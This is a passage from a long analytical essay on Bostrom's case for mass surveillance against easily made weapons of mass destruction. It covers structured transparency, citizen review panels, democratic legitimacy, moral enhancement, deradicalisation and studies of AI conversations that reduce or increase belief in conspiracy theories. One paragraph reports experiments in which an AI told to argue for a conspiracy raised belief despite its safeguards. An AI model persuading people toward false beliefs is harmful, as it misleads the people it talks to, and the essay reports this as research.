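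His evidence is thin, consisting of the novel, which he treats as a scenario for analysis, and scholars' descriptions of the nihilism of totalitarian movements, such as the Spanish fascist slogan "Long live death!" He gives no data or estimate of the fraction. Even the novel includes a second route, since Ye's main collaborator is an American billionaire motivated by radical environmentalism. Aum Shinrikyo developed in democratic Japan, and Kaczynski and Ivins grew up in the United States. Ayman al-Zawahiri, later the leader of Al-Qaeda, is a closer fit because Egyptian jailers reportedly tortured him in the early 1980s. But he had already joined a militant cell as a teenager, and Egypt was authoritarian rather than totalitarian.

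The effect doesn't have to be large to matter if the surveillance is mediocre. Suppose a system stops a share s of the attempts that would otherwise succeed. It does more harm than good once the number of attackers has grown by a factor of more than

1 / (1 − s)

If surveillance stops half of all attempts, doubling the number of attackers cancels the benefit. If it stops nine in ten, the number would have to grow tenfold, and if it stops 399 in 400, 400-fold. Ćirković's vicious circle is therefore a better argument against a crude police state than against a Panopticon that works as Bostrom describes, but governments could build the crude version sooner.

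### Bostrom's conditional claim

Many of these objections treat Bostrom as an advocate of the Panopticon. His defenders reply that his argument is conditional and that he reaches no overall verdict on the measures. Ćirković criticises the policies but also defends Bostrom against misreading. Ćirković holds that Bostrom's measures would increase the potential for totalitarianism only in proportion to the size of the threat.

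Cremer and Kemp misread Bostrom in places. They call extreme policing and surveillance his "preferred solution". They also say he dismisses discontinuing certain technologies, but the remarks they quote are about halting technology in general, and he would give up dangerous lines of research.

Their better point is that an aspiring autocrat could quote the argument and leave out its conditions. The article appeared in a policy journal and opens with a box of policy implications, one of which is that a general capacity to deal with such inventions would need real-time worldwide surveillance. A 2021 version for general readers suggested to anybody able to influence policing or global governance that fundamental changes might be the only way to stabilise civilization.

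Some of the remaining disagreement is about definitions. A weapon that vaccines or clean air would contain in time isn't a Type-1 vulnerability in Bostrom's sense. Critics who point to such defences are disputing whether any real weapon will meet his definition, and they could accept everything he says about one that does.

### Calm or panic

The danger of turnkey totalitarianism remains even if people build the surveillance system only as a precaution. Bostrom quotes the writer Julian Sanchez, who imagines compulsory cameras in every home that the authorities switch on only with a warrant. Officials might obey the law for many years, but the cameras would be hard to remove, and people who would misuse them out of panic or malice could one day control them. Bostrom accepts that keeping a system on standby would bring some of the harms of using it and might make oppression more likely. He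 adds that a well-designed system could inspire others to build versions without its democratic safeguards.

His main reply is that a careful project begun in calm times might pre-empt a worse one that a frightened government would build in a hurry, with fewer safeguards and perhaps worse motives. He thinks the protection might be worth it even if the careful project somewhat increased the risk of totalitarianism.

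Cremer and Kemp's own evidence partly supports this reply. The United States adopted the Patriot Act, which expanded the government's surveillance powers, only 45 days after the September 2001 attacks. Laws made that quickly are likely to be worse than laws made slowly. But a panicking government could also use a carefully designed system, and it could remove the safeguards much faster than it could install billions of cameras.

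The reply also depends on the odds. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance over the next 50 years that a crisis leads to a hasty surveillance system, and a 50 per cent chance that such a system turns into a tyranny. Waiting then carries a 10 per cent risk of tyranny. A careful system built now would carry less risk over the same period only if the chance of somebody turning it to oppression were below about 0.2 per cent a year. At 1 per cent a year, the risk over 50 years would be 39 per cent.

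## The case for surveillance that citizens design and limit

Bostrom says little about how to build the careful surveillance system he has in mind, and several writers have tried to work that out. They accept that governments may have to watch for catastrophic plots, but they think that who can see which information matters as much as how much data a system collects. If they are right, citizens have to decide how surveillance should work as well as whether to accept a Panopticon, and good public reasoning could make the monitoring narrow and accountable.

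### Provably beneficial surveillance

Nielsen finds Bostrom's remedy extreme and suspects there are alternatives, but he doesn't want to dismiss it by reflex. He asks whether anybody could design "provably beneficial surveillance", which would suppress catastrophic risks and leave people at least as free as they are today. In his rough sketch, "beneficial" would cover freedom to act, many kinds of privacy, and the ability to develop most science and technology.

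He uses "provable" to mean very strong guarantees, with mathematical proofs for the parts of a system that allow them, such as encryption, and strong practical safeguards for the rest. He thinks a mathematical proof is impossible for a whole system in the real world, since no theorem can show that a police force will behave well.

Nielsen is hopeful partly because past surveillance regimes had little outside oversight, rarely divided the work among organisations with different motives, and faced no effective competition, so designers have many obvious improvements to try. He also finds it surprising that individuals seem to have suffered so little at the hands of the NSA and of companies such as Apple, Google and Microsoft, since Apple knows far more about him than the Stasi, East Germany's secret police, knew about the typical citizen. Apple's record is weak evidence about governments, because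 Apple can't imprison anybody and its customers can leave. Nielsen offers no design of his own, but researchers in computer science and AI governance have worked on parts of one.

### What a bomb-sniffing dog tells the police

Their approach is structured transparency, which Bostrom also suggests. It requires several parties' consent and an information system designed so that each party learns only what it legitimately needs. The engineer Eric Drexler proposed the name, and *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency* (Trask, Bluemke and colleagues, 2020) sets out the theory.

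Ben Garfinkel, one of Trask's co-authors, illustrated the aim in a 2018 talk with the example of a bomb-sniffing dog. A police officer who suspects that a bag contains a bomb can open it and see everything inside, or leave it shut and learn nothing. With the dog, the officer learns only whether there is a bomb. The owner can also hear whether the dog barked, which makes it hard for the officer to lie.

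Most surveillance reveals more than investigators need to know. Trask and colleagues call this the bundling problem and give video as an example. To show that a suspect was in one place, police have to collect a lot of irrelevant and possibly invasive footage. Whoever receives it can copy it and use it for something else. An overseer appointed to prevent this would also have access to the footage and could misuse it.

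Trask and colleagues divide the solution into five components. Applied to Bostrom's freedom tags, they would work roughly like this:

| Component | What it guarantees | With freedom tags |
|---|---|---|
| Input privacy | Software can process data that its operators can't see | AI checks the feed, and no official can watch it |
| Output privacy | Nobody can work back from the result to the data | An alert doesn't reveal what else the wearer did that day |
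| Input verification | The data come from a source people trust | Officials can't plant fake footage |
| Output verification | The result comes from the agreed process | Auditors can confirm that the approved software ran |
| Flow governance | Nobody can change the rules alone | Several independent bodies must agree to any change |

Cryptography can limit much of what surveillance reveals. Garfinkel describes a case in which police know that one person robbed three banks but not who it was. They could collect the records of every phone near each bank, tens of thousands in all, and look for a number that appears on all three lists. With secure multiparty computation, which lets several parties calculate a joint result without showing each other their data, they could learn only the one or two numbers that match. He believes the Estonian government has used a similar method to find tax fraud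 without collecting companies' private records.

To govern how information flows, a designer can split a digital key among five bodies, such as a court, a parliamentary committee and a privacy regulator, so that any three can rebuild it and any two learn nothing about it. Suppose an aspiring autocrat has a 10 per cent chance of capturing each body, independently of the others. The chance of capturing at least three is then about 0.9 per cent, compared with 10 per cent if one body held the whole key. If the same president appoints all five, the chances are no longer independent and much of the protection disappears.

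### From the feed to a police visit

In *Security without Dystopia*, Drexler combines such tools into a system for detecting plans for hijackings, bombs or bioterrorism. It would work in steps:

1. AI systems inside a sealed environment read rich sources of information.
2. They can follow any clue, but can report only specific signs of a threat.
3. Human investigators can ask only questions that concern a particular case, and only a limited number of them.
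4. Strong evidence of a serious threat unlocks more information, much as a subpoena would.
5. Decision-makers receive the relevant findings and act on them.

Names and faces stay hidden until someone with the right permission reveals them. Time limits can seal old records, and overseers can withdraw permissions from investigators who abuse them. The limit on queries is a simple but powerful safeguard, since investigators allowed 1,000 personal queries a year would need 80,000 years to look up everyone in a country of 80 million.

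Drexler says that such a system would reliably preclude mass surveillance, but this is true only of surveillance by people, because the AI would still read data on the whole population. This might reassure citizens who worry about nosy officials, but those who worry that a later government will change the rules have less reason to be reassured.

Structured transparency also doesn't make detection more accurate. Garfinkel says that the more accurate the dog is, the less it violates privacy. If software wrongly flags 8 million people a day worldwide, as in the earlier example, a limit of 1,000 questions is too low to be useful, and a higher limit makes the surveillance intrusive again.

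Engineers have already built some parts of such a system. Lawfare, a website on law and national security, describes a demonstration by the nonprofit OpenMined, the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic, each of which could inspect the code before it ran on private data from several organisations. A system covering a country would be much larger, and Drexler expects complexity and the number of ways to fail to grow with scale.

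Trask and colleagues also warn that an ill-intentioned company could use perfectly encrypted tools to learn how to manipulate its users. The tools enforce whatever flow of information their designers consider ideal, so one must always ask "ideal for whom?"

### A hundred strangers and a vote

One way to give the public a say is to involve citizens in individual decisions. In Bostrom's variant of the Panopticon, the authorities see the full feed only if at least ten of 100 randomly chosen citizens find an anonymous clip worrying.

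If people judge independently, the result depends on what share of the public would find the clip worrying:

| Share of the public who would find the clip worrying | Chance that the panel passes it on |
|---|---|
| 2% | 0.003% |
| 5% | 3% |
| 10% | 55% |
| 15% | 94% |
| 20% | 99.8% |

This is a surprisingly good filter. If 2 per cent of people would worry about a typical false alarm, the panels would cut false alarms from 8 million a day to about 300. If 20 per cent would worry about a genuine plot, the panels would miss only about one plot in 430, which just meets the standard of 399 in 400 from the earlier example. But the filter is sensitive to small differences. If 5 per cent of people, rather than 2 per cent, would worry about a typical false alarm, about 225,000 a day would reach the authorities.

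A panel of laypeople reviewing surveillance clips would also fail to catch plots that only specialists can recognise. The panel is more likely to spot someone building a bomb at home, but a biologist making a pathogen may look to a layperson like any other biologist. If only one viewer in a hundred sees the danger, the panel will almost never pass the clip on.

Showing 8 million clips a day to 100 people each would require 800 million viewings, so everyone on Earth, including children, would have to watch a clip about every ten days. A clip of somebody successfully building an easy weapon would also show 100 strangers how to make it.

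### Monitors that forget

Unlike a human reviewer, an AI monitor might not have to remember what it has seen. *Defense favoured coordination design sketches* describes an AI auditor that two organisations hire together after agreeing on the questions it should answer. It reads all of one organisation's data, requests anything that seems to be missing and writes a report for both. The operators then delete the data from its servers. Similarly, an AI could monitor the feed from a freedom tag for signs of a weapon, report either "nothing" or an alert, and then have its memory wiped.

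The model can forget a feed it has only read, because the information sits in working memory that engineers can erase. If engineers also train the model on the feed, some of the information may end up in the model itself, and *FORGETMENOT* (2026) notes that reliably removing such information remains an open problem. Officials would be tempted to train on real feeds because they would have few examples of genuine plots.

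Wiping also destroys evidence. Someone who lost a job after a false alarm would want to show the footage that triggered it. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, a proposal for verification between rival states, offers a possible solution. Inspectors receive only signed hashes, which are short codes computed from confidential records. Changing a record changes its hash, so if the owner later produces the record, inspectors can tell whether it is the original. Wearers could likewise keep their own footage while the state kept only the hashes.

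The public should help decide what a monitor forgets. *What should AI forget?* (2026) reports 179 incidents in which 146 participants had told an AI assistant something they wanted it to forget. The researchers sorted the incidents into 15 categories, some of which, such as moments of emotional vulnerability, are missing from conventional lists of sensitive data. They concluded that information's usefulness in the moment does not by itself justify keeping it.

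The same technology could also monitor those who run the surveillance. In another of the design sketches, AI reads an agency's internal records in a sealed environment and flags contradictions with its public claims. The example is the British Post Office, whose reliance on a faulty computer system, Horizon, led to hundreds of wrongful prosecutions. According to the sketch, the basic function is possible with current AI, but agencies may resist and legislatures may have to force them to hand over data. This would partly answer Cremer and Kemp's complaint that surveillance leaves the powerful unwatched.

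One reader of the design sketches worried that if every tool relies on the same class of models, the tools will all fail in the same way. This is a serious danger for a monitor, because an attacker who found one blind spot could use it anywhere.

### What makes a rule legitimate

Even a well-designed surveillance system would coerce people who never wanted it. A rule is legitimate, as the term is used here, if the state may rightly enforce it even against those who disagree. The middle view requires legitimacy in this sense, though Bostrom's argument does not.

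Legitimacy is different from individual consent. No government could get everyone to consent to monitoring, since plotters would refuse. A good outcome also doesn't make surveillance legitimate. A dictator who secretly installed the Panopticon and stopped a plague would have saved billions of lives, but would still have had no right to install it. Popularity isn't enough either. If a frightened public jailed a hundred innocent people for every plotter, those people could reasonably object.

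In *Between Facts and Norms* (1992), the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas bases legitimacy on procedure. He argues that a norm is valid only if everyone it might affect could agree to it in a rational discussion. Because the test is whether they could agree, one stubborn refusal doesn't defeat a rule. But the discussion has to be open to all, and people must be free to challenge the reasons and propose alternatives. Citizens who could only accept or reject a finished Panopticon would not have had such a discussion.

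The American philosopher David Estlund points out that if fairness were all that mattered, a government could decide by flipping a coin. In *Democratic Authority* (2008), he argues that democratic decisions are legitimate because the procedure tends to make good ones. The procedure has to do better than chance, and better than any other that everyone with a reasonable point of view could accept. He rejects rule by experts even if some people know best, because others can reasonably dispute who those people are. His model is the jury, whose verdict a jailer should normally carry out even though some verdicts are wrong.

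Hélène Landemore, a political theorist at Yale, argues in *Democratic Reason* (2013) that a large and diverse group is likely to decide better than a few experts, because its members see different parts of a problem. One of her arguments uses Condorcet's jury theorem, an eighteenth-century result about majority votes. If 101 people vote independently on a yes-or-no question and each is right 55 per cent of the time, the majority is right 84 per cent of the time. With 1,001 people, it is right more than 99.9 per cent of the time.

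The theorem also implies that larger groups do worse when each person is more likely to be wrong than right. If each person is right only 45 per cent of the time, perhaps because officials have withheld the facts or everybody is frightened, a majority of 101 people is right 16 per cent of the time, and a majority of 1,001 almost never is. So on an epistemic account like Estlund's or Landemore's, a vote taken in a panic, on evidence kept secret from the voters, may have little legitimacy, however many people take part.

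*Opacity as Constitutional Capacity* treats privacy and the state's ability to see what people are doing as interdependent parts of democratic capacity. If citizens voted away so much privacy that dissidents could no longer organise, later votes would be worse and the original decision would be much harder to reverse.

### When the reasons must stay secret

Public reasoning is difficult when explaining a danger would spread it, because citizens can't accept reasons they haven't heard. Bostrom acknowledges that people might regard a government as dangerously unaccountable if it justifies draconian measures with secret information.

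The best reply is that the public can debate the rules for secrecy without knowing the secrets. The political theorist Dennis Thompson argued in *Democratic Secrecy* (1999) that a secret policy can be justified only if people have openly discussed the decision to allow such secrets. Long before anyone finds a black ball, citizens could decide what officials may monitor in an emergency, which scientists must confirm the danger, who can overrule them and when the powers lapse.

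Officials would then have to show that they were following the rules citizens had set. Garfinkel describes work by Joshua Kroll on zero-knowledge proofs, which can show that an agency is following a publicly approved protocol without revealing the protocol's details. Such a proof can't show that the danger is real. Citizens could examine the evidence of danger in confidence, but the group would have to be small. If each member has a 1 per cent chance of leaking the evidence, the chance of a leak is 11 per cent with 12 members and 63 per cent with 100.

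A harder problem is that narrow monitoring reveals what the police are looking for. If they suddenly start tracking purchases of glass, metal and batteries, students will work out why, as they do in Bostrom's story about easy nukes. Monitoring everything reveals much less but invades everybody's privacy. For the weapons that are easiest to make, citizens may therefore have to choose between keeping the method secret and keeping their privacy.

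### When a country says no

A country might debate surveillance thoroughly and still refuse to monitor its people. Bostrom considers this refusal unacceptable if a weapon requires only one successful attacker, because the refusal endangers everybody else.

Habermas's principle covers everyone a norm might affect, including foreigners who could die if a country refuses surveillance, so a purely national debate can't settle the matter. But the principle counts equally against a superpower that imposes freedom tags on people who had no say in the rule.

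The most promising solution is for other countries to insist on protection without dictating the method. This is consistent with Bostrom's argument, because he would accept any other safeguard that worked almost perfectly. A country might reject the tags but close its riskiest laboratories and admit inspectors to the rest.

States have accepted similar intrusions before. Drexler notes that the United States and the Soviet Union allowed inspections of each other's missile sites, with limits on how often inspectors came and what they could see. Uppsala University's *Who Watches?* covers 99 verification mechanisms in 31 arms control agreements. In two-party agreements, the parties inspected each other in 95 per cent of cases. In agreements among several parties, a body set up by the treaty or an outside organisation carried out the inspections in 47 per cent of cases. A wary country might therefore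 accept inspectors who don't work for its rivals.

Some countries might still refuse every alternative. If each of the 193 members of the United Nations independently had a 99 per cent chance of agreeing, the chance that all would agree would be only 14 per cent. Pressure on the last holdout would then have to be justified by the danger to people outside that country, much as self-defence is, and deliberation could at most limit how far the pressure went. Such pressure has dangers too. Barnett and Scher favour an international halt to dangerous AI development, yet they rate the risk that it would lock in a bad regime as medium and the halt's other main risks as low.

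### When the burden falls on a minority

A majority can easily accept surveillance that mostly affects other people. Suppose that in a country of 80 million, software wrongly flags 1 per cent of a religious minority of 4 million and 0.01 per cent of everybody else. It flags 40,000 people in the minority and 7,600 outside it. Only 0.06 per cent of the population is wrongly flagged, which might sound acceptable to a voter outside the minority, whose risk is one in 10,000. A member of the minority faces a risk a hundred times higher.

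Bostrom's citizen panels could make this worse. Because ten votes out of 100 are enough to send a clip to the authorities, a small prejudiced group can decide the outcome. If one person in ten voted to investigate any member of the minority, whatever the clip showed, more than half of those clips would reach the authorities even if nobody else found them worrying. Blurring faces would help only if clothes, accents and homes didn't identify the group.

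Neither Habermas nor Estlund treats a majority vote as sufficient. Habermas's principle requires that the 4 million be able to accept the rule, and Estlund's condition covers every reasonable point of view, including theirs. This could mean publishing error rates for each group and giving one of the five keys to a body that the minority trusts. Garfinkel adds that zero-knowledge proofs can show that a secret protocol has certain fairness properties, but somebody must still choose the properties, and they can conflict. If the share of plotters differs between two groups, an imperfect detector generally can't have both equal error rates and equally reliable alerts for the two groups.

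The simplest protection is to monitor everybody in the same way, including ministers and police chiefs, so that the people who vote for the monitoring also live under it. But this makes the system much more intrusive. A watch list might require tags for a few thousand people, while equal treatment would require them for everyone in a country of 80 million. Random checks would share the burden fairly with less monitoring, but checks that reach one person in a hundred on a given day would miss 99 of every 100 people building a bomb that day.

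## Whether better reasoning reaches the people who would do harm

All the monitoring described so far is meant to catch a few people who want to kill on a vast scale. If better reasoning could change their minds, a society would need less of it. Philosophers debated a version of this idea years before AI could hold a conversation.

### Cleverer but no better

Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu began the dispute with a 2008 paper on cognitive enhancement, which means using drugs, genetic changes or other methods to make people think better. They developed their case in the book *Unfit for the Future* (2012). The bioethicist John Harris (2010), who attacks the 2008 paper in *Moral Enhancement and Freedom*, quotes its five claims, which amount to this:

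1. It is much easier to cause great harm than to do an equal amount of good.
2. Scientific progress lets ever smaller groups, and even individuals, harm millions of people, and cognitive enhancement would speed it up.
3. Some people in a huge population are bound to want to cause such harm, unless humanity is extensively morally enhanced.
4. Nobody can yet improve people's morals enough to prevent this, and nobody is likely to be able to soon.
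5. Scientific progress is therefore in one respect for the worse, and cognitive enhancement adds to the danger until effective moral enhancement arrives.

They use "moral enhancement" to mean strengthening altruism and the sense of justice, through both education and biology. They concluded in 2008 that it should be compulsory if anyone develops safe and effective methods. The second and third claims are close to the case Bostrom made 11 years later about easily weaponized technology, but he expects far less from efforts to improve people's motives.

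Harris calls the first claim "manifestly absurd". In December 2009, Jasper Schuringa overpowered a fellow passenger who was trying to set off a bomb on a flight to Detroit, and probably saved all 290 people on board within moments. Vaccines save millions of lives, and giving a child a dose takes seconds.

Persson and Savulescu (2011) answered in *Getting Moral Enhancement Right* that Schuringa needed a rare opportunity to save many lives. Almost any driver could plough into a crowd today, but very few will get a chance to save as many people. Persson and Savulescu compare a human life to a house of cards, which falls if somebody removes one card. Eradicating smallpox took a ten-year programme that had to reach every country, and spreading a disease takes less medical knowledge than preventing one.

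Their argument is stronger, but the claim is about what people can do on an average day. It is little evidence of whether a defence can stop a particular weapon. An air filter installed last year, for example, protects a building without anyone having to be in the right place at the right moment.

### No moral right to privacy

In *Unfit for the Future*, Persson and Savulescu also conclude that citizens of liberal democracies should be ready to give up privacy to stop terrorists with weapons of mass destruction. They support this by denying that anyone has a moral right to privacy.

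Persson and Savulescu set out the reasoning most fully in *The Impossibility of a Moral Right to Privacy* (2022). They define a right to privacy as a right that other people do not acquire certain information about you. They argue that acquiring information is something that happens to a person whose eyes are open, not an action, and that nobody can have a duty to avoid a state that is not under their direct control. People do control how they get information and what they do with it, and they can violate rights in doing so, for example by breaking into a house or by blackmail. Persson and Savulescu add a thought experiment in which God knows everything about everybody. If people had a right to privacy, God would violate it constantly and could not be morally perfect. The philosopher Björn Lundgren (2025) replies in *God and the Possibility of a Moral Right to Privacy* that such a right does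 not conflict with God's moral perfection.

Even if the argument succeeds, it permits a government to do much less than it may seem to. Forcing people to wear a camera is an action, and so is everything an official does with the footage. Persson and Savulescu also accept, in *The Irrelevance of a Moral Right to Privacy for Biomedical Moral Enhancement*, that a state may be justified in granting legal rights to privacy. So the case for or against the High-tech Panopticon would still depend on its methods and uses, which most of its critics already focus on.

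*Book review* (2012), an essay on Kaj Sotala's website, criticizes Persson and Savulescu's book for dismissing the right to privacy in four pages without considering harmless people with alarming secrets. If everybody knew about the disturbing fantasies of someone who would never hurt anyone, neighbours and employers would shun that person to be safe. They would do so because people give more weight to a possible harm than to an equal benefit, a tendency that Persson and Savulescu's own argument relies on. The essay suggests that the resulting misery could outweigh the suffering from several nuclear terrorist attacks. That may be true of attacks with crude nuclear bombs, but the misery would hardly outweigh the suffering from an agent that kills billions.

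### Whether knowledge makes people good

In response to Persson and Savulescu's 2008 argument, the bioethicist Elizabeth Fenton pointed out that inventing a biological form of moral enhancement would require the scientific progress they fear. Her paper, *The perils of failing to enhance*, also argues that they undervalue what cleverer scientists could do against other threats, such as climate change. Persson and Savulescu had compared scientific progress to a lottery with a 1 per cent chance of losing everything and a 2 per cent chance of a small gain. Fenton replies that the gain looks small only to people who are already healthy and rich. Gordon and Ragonese, in *Cognitive and Moral Enhancement*, extend a similar objection by Harris and argue that holding back cognitive enhancement would threaten the development of moral enhancement too.

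Persson and Savulescu replied to Fenton that they never wanted to put science on hold. They want both cognitive and moral enhancement, with some of the research devoted to the moral kind. They also said their argument gives special weight to even slight risks of a major catastrophe. That view is defensible, but it applies to slowing science as well as to continuing it, since a society that fails to invent a vaccine in time also runs a slight risk of catastrophe.

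Harris's main objection matters more here because it concerns what reasoning can do. He thinks education, upbringing and general improvements in thinking are the only proven ways to make people more moral. He argues that prejudice usually includes claims about the world, which other people can show to be false, and is seldom a gut reaction like a fear of spiders. He credits education, public disapproval and legislation with a dramatic fall in racism over a century.

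Persson and Savulescu agree that argument helps against racism, but they suspect that much tolerance is a façade, citing the violence in Yugoslavia and Rwanda in the 1990s. People often know what is right and don't do it. In *Moral Bioenhancement, Freedom and Reason* (2016), they add that some people at the psychopathic end of the spectrum may fully understand that they ought to help others but feel no sympathy. Better reasoning would not give such people a new motive to help.

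Aum Shinrikyo fits the argument that better reasoning may not stop people who would do harm. Ikuo Hayashi, who released nerve gas on a Tokyo train for the cult, was a heart surgeon. The cult's chemists were trained scientists, and their training made them useful to it.

Harris also makes a point that Persson and Savulescu never really answer. In 2008 they wanted moral enhancement of the magnitude "required to ensure" that nobody misuses these weapons, but by 2016 they were writing about improving people's motivation. Harris (2016), in *Moral Blindness*, calls this a retreat, and he seems to be right. A treatment that makes people kinder on average reduces the number of would-be mass killers, but not to zero. Where one successful attack is enough, Bostrom's arithmetic on the remainder shows how little the reduction helps.

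The only thing Persson and Savulescu describe that would ensure safety is the God Machine, an imaginary computer that reads every mind and changes any decision to commit murder, torture or rape before the person can act on it. They concede that this is not moral enhancement, because it stops people from acting on their motives without changing those motives. It amounts to perfect surveillance with no false alarms, and they don't expect anyone to build it.

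Of the five claims, the one about a tiny malevolent fraction holds up best. Harm is easier than benefit in most everyday circumstances. Whether science is putting mass destruction into more hands is an empirical question, and Hanson doubts that it is. The conclusion holds in its modest form, that better thinking has a drawback in one respect, but it doesn't follow that a society would be safer with worse thinking. Nobody in the dispute thinks biological moral enhancement is close, and making it compulsory wouldn't replace policing, because somebody in every country would have to find the people who avoided it, who would probably include the people it was for.

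### Talking people out of conspiracy theories

Neither side had much evidence on whether argument can change the minds of dangerous people. The best recent experiments concern conspiracy theories, which are relevant because Aum and many other violent groups have believed in elaborate plots against them.

In 2024 Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand published an experiment in *Science* with 2,190 Americans who believed a conspiracy theory. Each participant described the theory and their evidence for it, then had a three-round conversation with the AI model GPT-4 Turbo, which tried to change their mind by answering that evidence. A control group talked to the AI about something unrelated. Belief in the chosen theory fell by about 20 per cent on average. The drop remained two months later, and it occurred even among people who said the theory was important to their identity. A professional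 fact-checker rated 128 of the AI's claims and found 99 per cent of them true and none false.

*Just the Facts* (2026) reports effects of 0.79 and 1.15 standard deviations in the two studies, which is very large for an attempt at persuasion. It then tests why the method works. The effect held up when the researchers told people what the AI was trying to do, framed the conversation as a debate, halved the length of the replies, or replaced the conversation with a single tailored message. It shrank substantially only when they told the AI to persuade without facts and evidence. Rapport, storytelling and appeals to empathy contributed little. Boissin and colleagues had found in 2025 that the conversations also worked on people who thought they were talking to a human.

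Harris could take a lot of comfort from this, because relevant information changed beliefs that people hold stubbornly and often angrily. Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026) have since applied the approach to theories about events that are still unfolding, in *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*. That is closer to when a recruiter would be at work.

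Conversations with AI can also strengthen belief in conspiracy theories. *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) reports experiments with people who were unsure about a theory. An AI told to argue for the theory raised belief about as much as one told to argue against it lowered belief, and the model's standard safeguards made little difference. Telling the model to use only accurate information greatly weakened its ability to mislead, and a second, corrective conversation undid the increase in belief. Both remedies depend on someone choosing to apply them, which a cult running its own model would not do.

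### What the volunteers were not

These participants were volunteers in online studies, and hardly any of them can have wanted to kill anyone. If one person in a million is undeterrable, the figure Bostrom uses, a sample of 2,190 has about a one in 460 chance of including even one. Belief could therefore fall by 20 per cent on average without falling at all among the people who would use a black ball to do harm. The experiments also measured only what people said they believed, so they don't show whether someone who believes in a plot somewhat less would abandon a plan to harm others.

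Programmes for people who have already joined violent groups come closer to reaching those who would do harm, but the evidence about them is much weaker. The most careful evaluation concerns Sri Lanka, where nearly 12,000 former members of the Tamil Tigers, a separatist group that carried out many suicide bombings, went through rehabilitation after the army defeated it in 2009. *Deradicalizing Detained Terrorists* (Webber et al., 2018) compared detainees who received the full programme with those who received a minimal version. Over a year, extremist attitudes fell more in the first group. The full programme offered vocational training, education and other ways to regain a sense of personal worth, so argument was only part of it. The detainees were not assigned at random, and they had an obvious reason to give reassuring answers. The Tamil Tigers had also ceased to exist, so rejoining them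 was no longer a realistic option.

Saudi Arabia's programme has relied more on argument, having clerics debate doctrine with prisoners. The government reported very few relapses at first, but in 2009 it published a list of 85 wanted militants, 11 of whom were former Guantánamo detainees who had been through the programme. One of them, Said al-Shihri, had become deputy leader of Al-Qaeda in the Arabian Peninsula.

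Sarah Carthy and colleagues (2020) reviewed 19 studies of counter-narratives, which are messages meant to prevent radicalisation by undercutting extremist propaganda. They found a small overall effect on risk factors for radicalisation, such as hostility to outsiders, and no significant effect on the intention to act violently.

Better studies would be hard to run because relapse is rare. Thomas Renard found in 2020 that fewer than 5 per cent of 557 people convicted of jihadist terrorism in Belgium had returned to it. If a new programme halved a 5 per cent relapse rate, a randomised trial would need about 900 convicted terrorists in each group to have a good chance of detecting the improvement, which is more than most countries have. The low rate is encouraging, but it comes from people the police had already caught and were presumably still watching.

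Persuasion would also have to last much longer than two months, though that is a long time for a psychology experiment. If it won over all 80 potential attackers in the earlier example, and each then had a 1 per cent chance per year of relapsing, about 21 would have relapsed after 30 years.

### One mind or nearly all of them

A society that relies on persuasion has to find the dangerous people, get them to talk, and change their minds for good. Suppose it talked with half of the 8,000 people in Bostrom's residual, and a quarter of those permanently gave up the idea of violence. That would be a great success by the standards of any existing programme, but 7,000 would remain. The people it missed would tend to be the most determined, since they are the least likely to agree to talk. If surveillance or repression created new recruits meanwhile, as in the Ye Wenjie effect, the number could grow.

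An attacker who wants help from a reasoning tool faces none of these obstacles. They look for the tool themselves, need nobody's agreement, and need it to work once. So a general improvement in reasoning, of the kind Persson and Savulescu worried about, has two effects on the expected number of successful attacks. If it persuades a share w of the attackers to stop and multiplies the remaining attackers' chance of success by k, the number changes by a factor of

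(1 − w) × k

If a tool turned away 20 per cent of attackers, as a naive reading of the conspiracy experiments would suggest, a 25 per cent rise in the others' chance of success would cancel the gain. Developers can try to dissuade some attackers without helping the rest by building a tool that argues with anyone but refuses to help with weapons, though this helps only as long as attackers have no other tool to turn to.

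The asymmetry is weaker for weapons that need a team. Bostrom's bio-doom scenario requires five semi-skilled people for a year. If each has an independent 20 per cent chance of changing their mind and going to the police, the chance that at least one does is 67 per cent, compared with 20 per cent for a single attacker. Modest persuasion could therefore help a lot against plots that depend on accomplices, but most of that benefit would disappear if AI could do the accomplices' work.

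Even lone attackers usually have people close to them. Paul Gill and colleagues (2014) studied 119 lone-actor terrorists in the United States and Europe and found that in 64 per cent of cases family or friends knew that the person intended to engage in terrorism. Those relatives and friends are ordinary people whom argument and evidence can persuade. Theodore Kaczynski was as immune to persuasion as anyone, and he had been making bombs for 17 years when *The Washington Post* printed his manifesto in 1995. But his brother David and David's wife recognised the ideas in it, and David went to the FBI.

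## How close small groups are to mass destruction

Kaczynski killed three people in all his years of making bombs. The number stayed low mostly because homemade bombs are poorly suited to killing many people. How much surveillance a society needs depends on whether and how soon someone like him could get a far deadlier weapon.

### Recipes for ruin

Nielsen uses "recipe for ruin" to mean easily followed instructions for causing catastrophic damage, or even ending humanity, that governments could hardly control. He thinks many arguments about catastrophic risk depend mainly on whether such recipes exist. For most of his life he implicitly believed what he calls the Friendly World Hypothesis, that such recipes are extremely unlikely ever to appear. He now thinks this view was sensible when even medium-scale destruction was hard to cause, but that the last hundred years of science should make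 people doubt it. He complains that many technology enthusiasts take it for granted and that some people don't want to discuss the question.

The energy needed for mass destruction is cheap. A one-kilotonne explosion releases about 4 trillion joules, and Nielsen estimates that the same energy in wholesale electricity would cost around $50,000. An American B83 thermonuclear bomb costs even less, about $8,000 per kilotonne in 2023 dollars. The cost of energy therefore does not rule out a cheaper way to make such weapons.

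Nielsen thinks it is reasonable, up to a point, to argue that if mass destruction were easy, natural processes would already have caused it and humans wouldn't be here. But water molecules, for example, can form an exponentially large number of arrangements, and billions of years of chance have tried almost none of them. Someone who understood water deeply could search for a dangerous arrangement on purpose, though Nielsen doesn't suggest that one is likely to exist.

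He doesn't think anyone can test either hypothesis in the usual way. Inventing a cheap technology that wiped everybody out would refute the Friendly World Hypothesis, but it wouldn't show that the disaster had been nearly inevitable. People also can't judge technologies one at a time, because the danger of each depends on the others. Fire, for example, does less harm where people have fire engines, fire-resistant materials and building codes.

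That leaves judgments of plausibility, which Nielsen thinks depend heavily on people's training. Physicists have seen simple rules produce shocking results and tend to expect more such results. But expertise can also mislead. Admiral William Leahy, President Truman's chief of staff, had taught physics and chemistry, and he insisted "as an expert in explosives" that the atomic bomb would never go off.

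Researchers can study actual attackers and experiments involving disease and computer hacking, but they can judge claims about weapons nobody has imagined only by how plausible they seem.

### Three attempts

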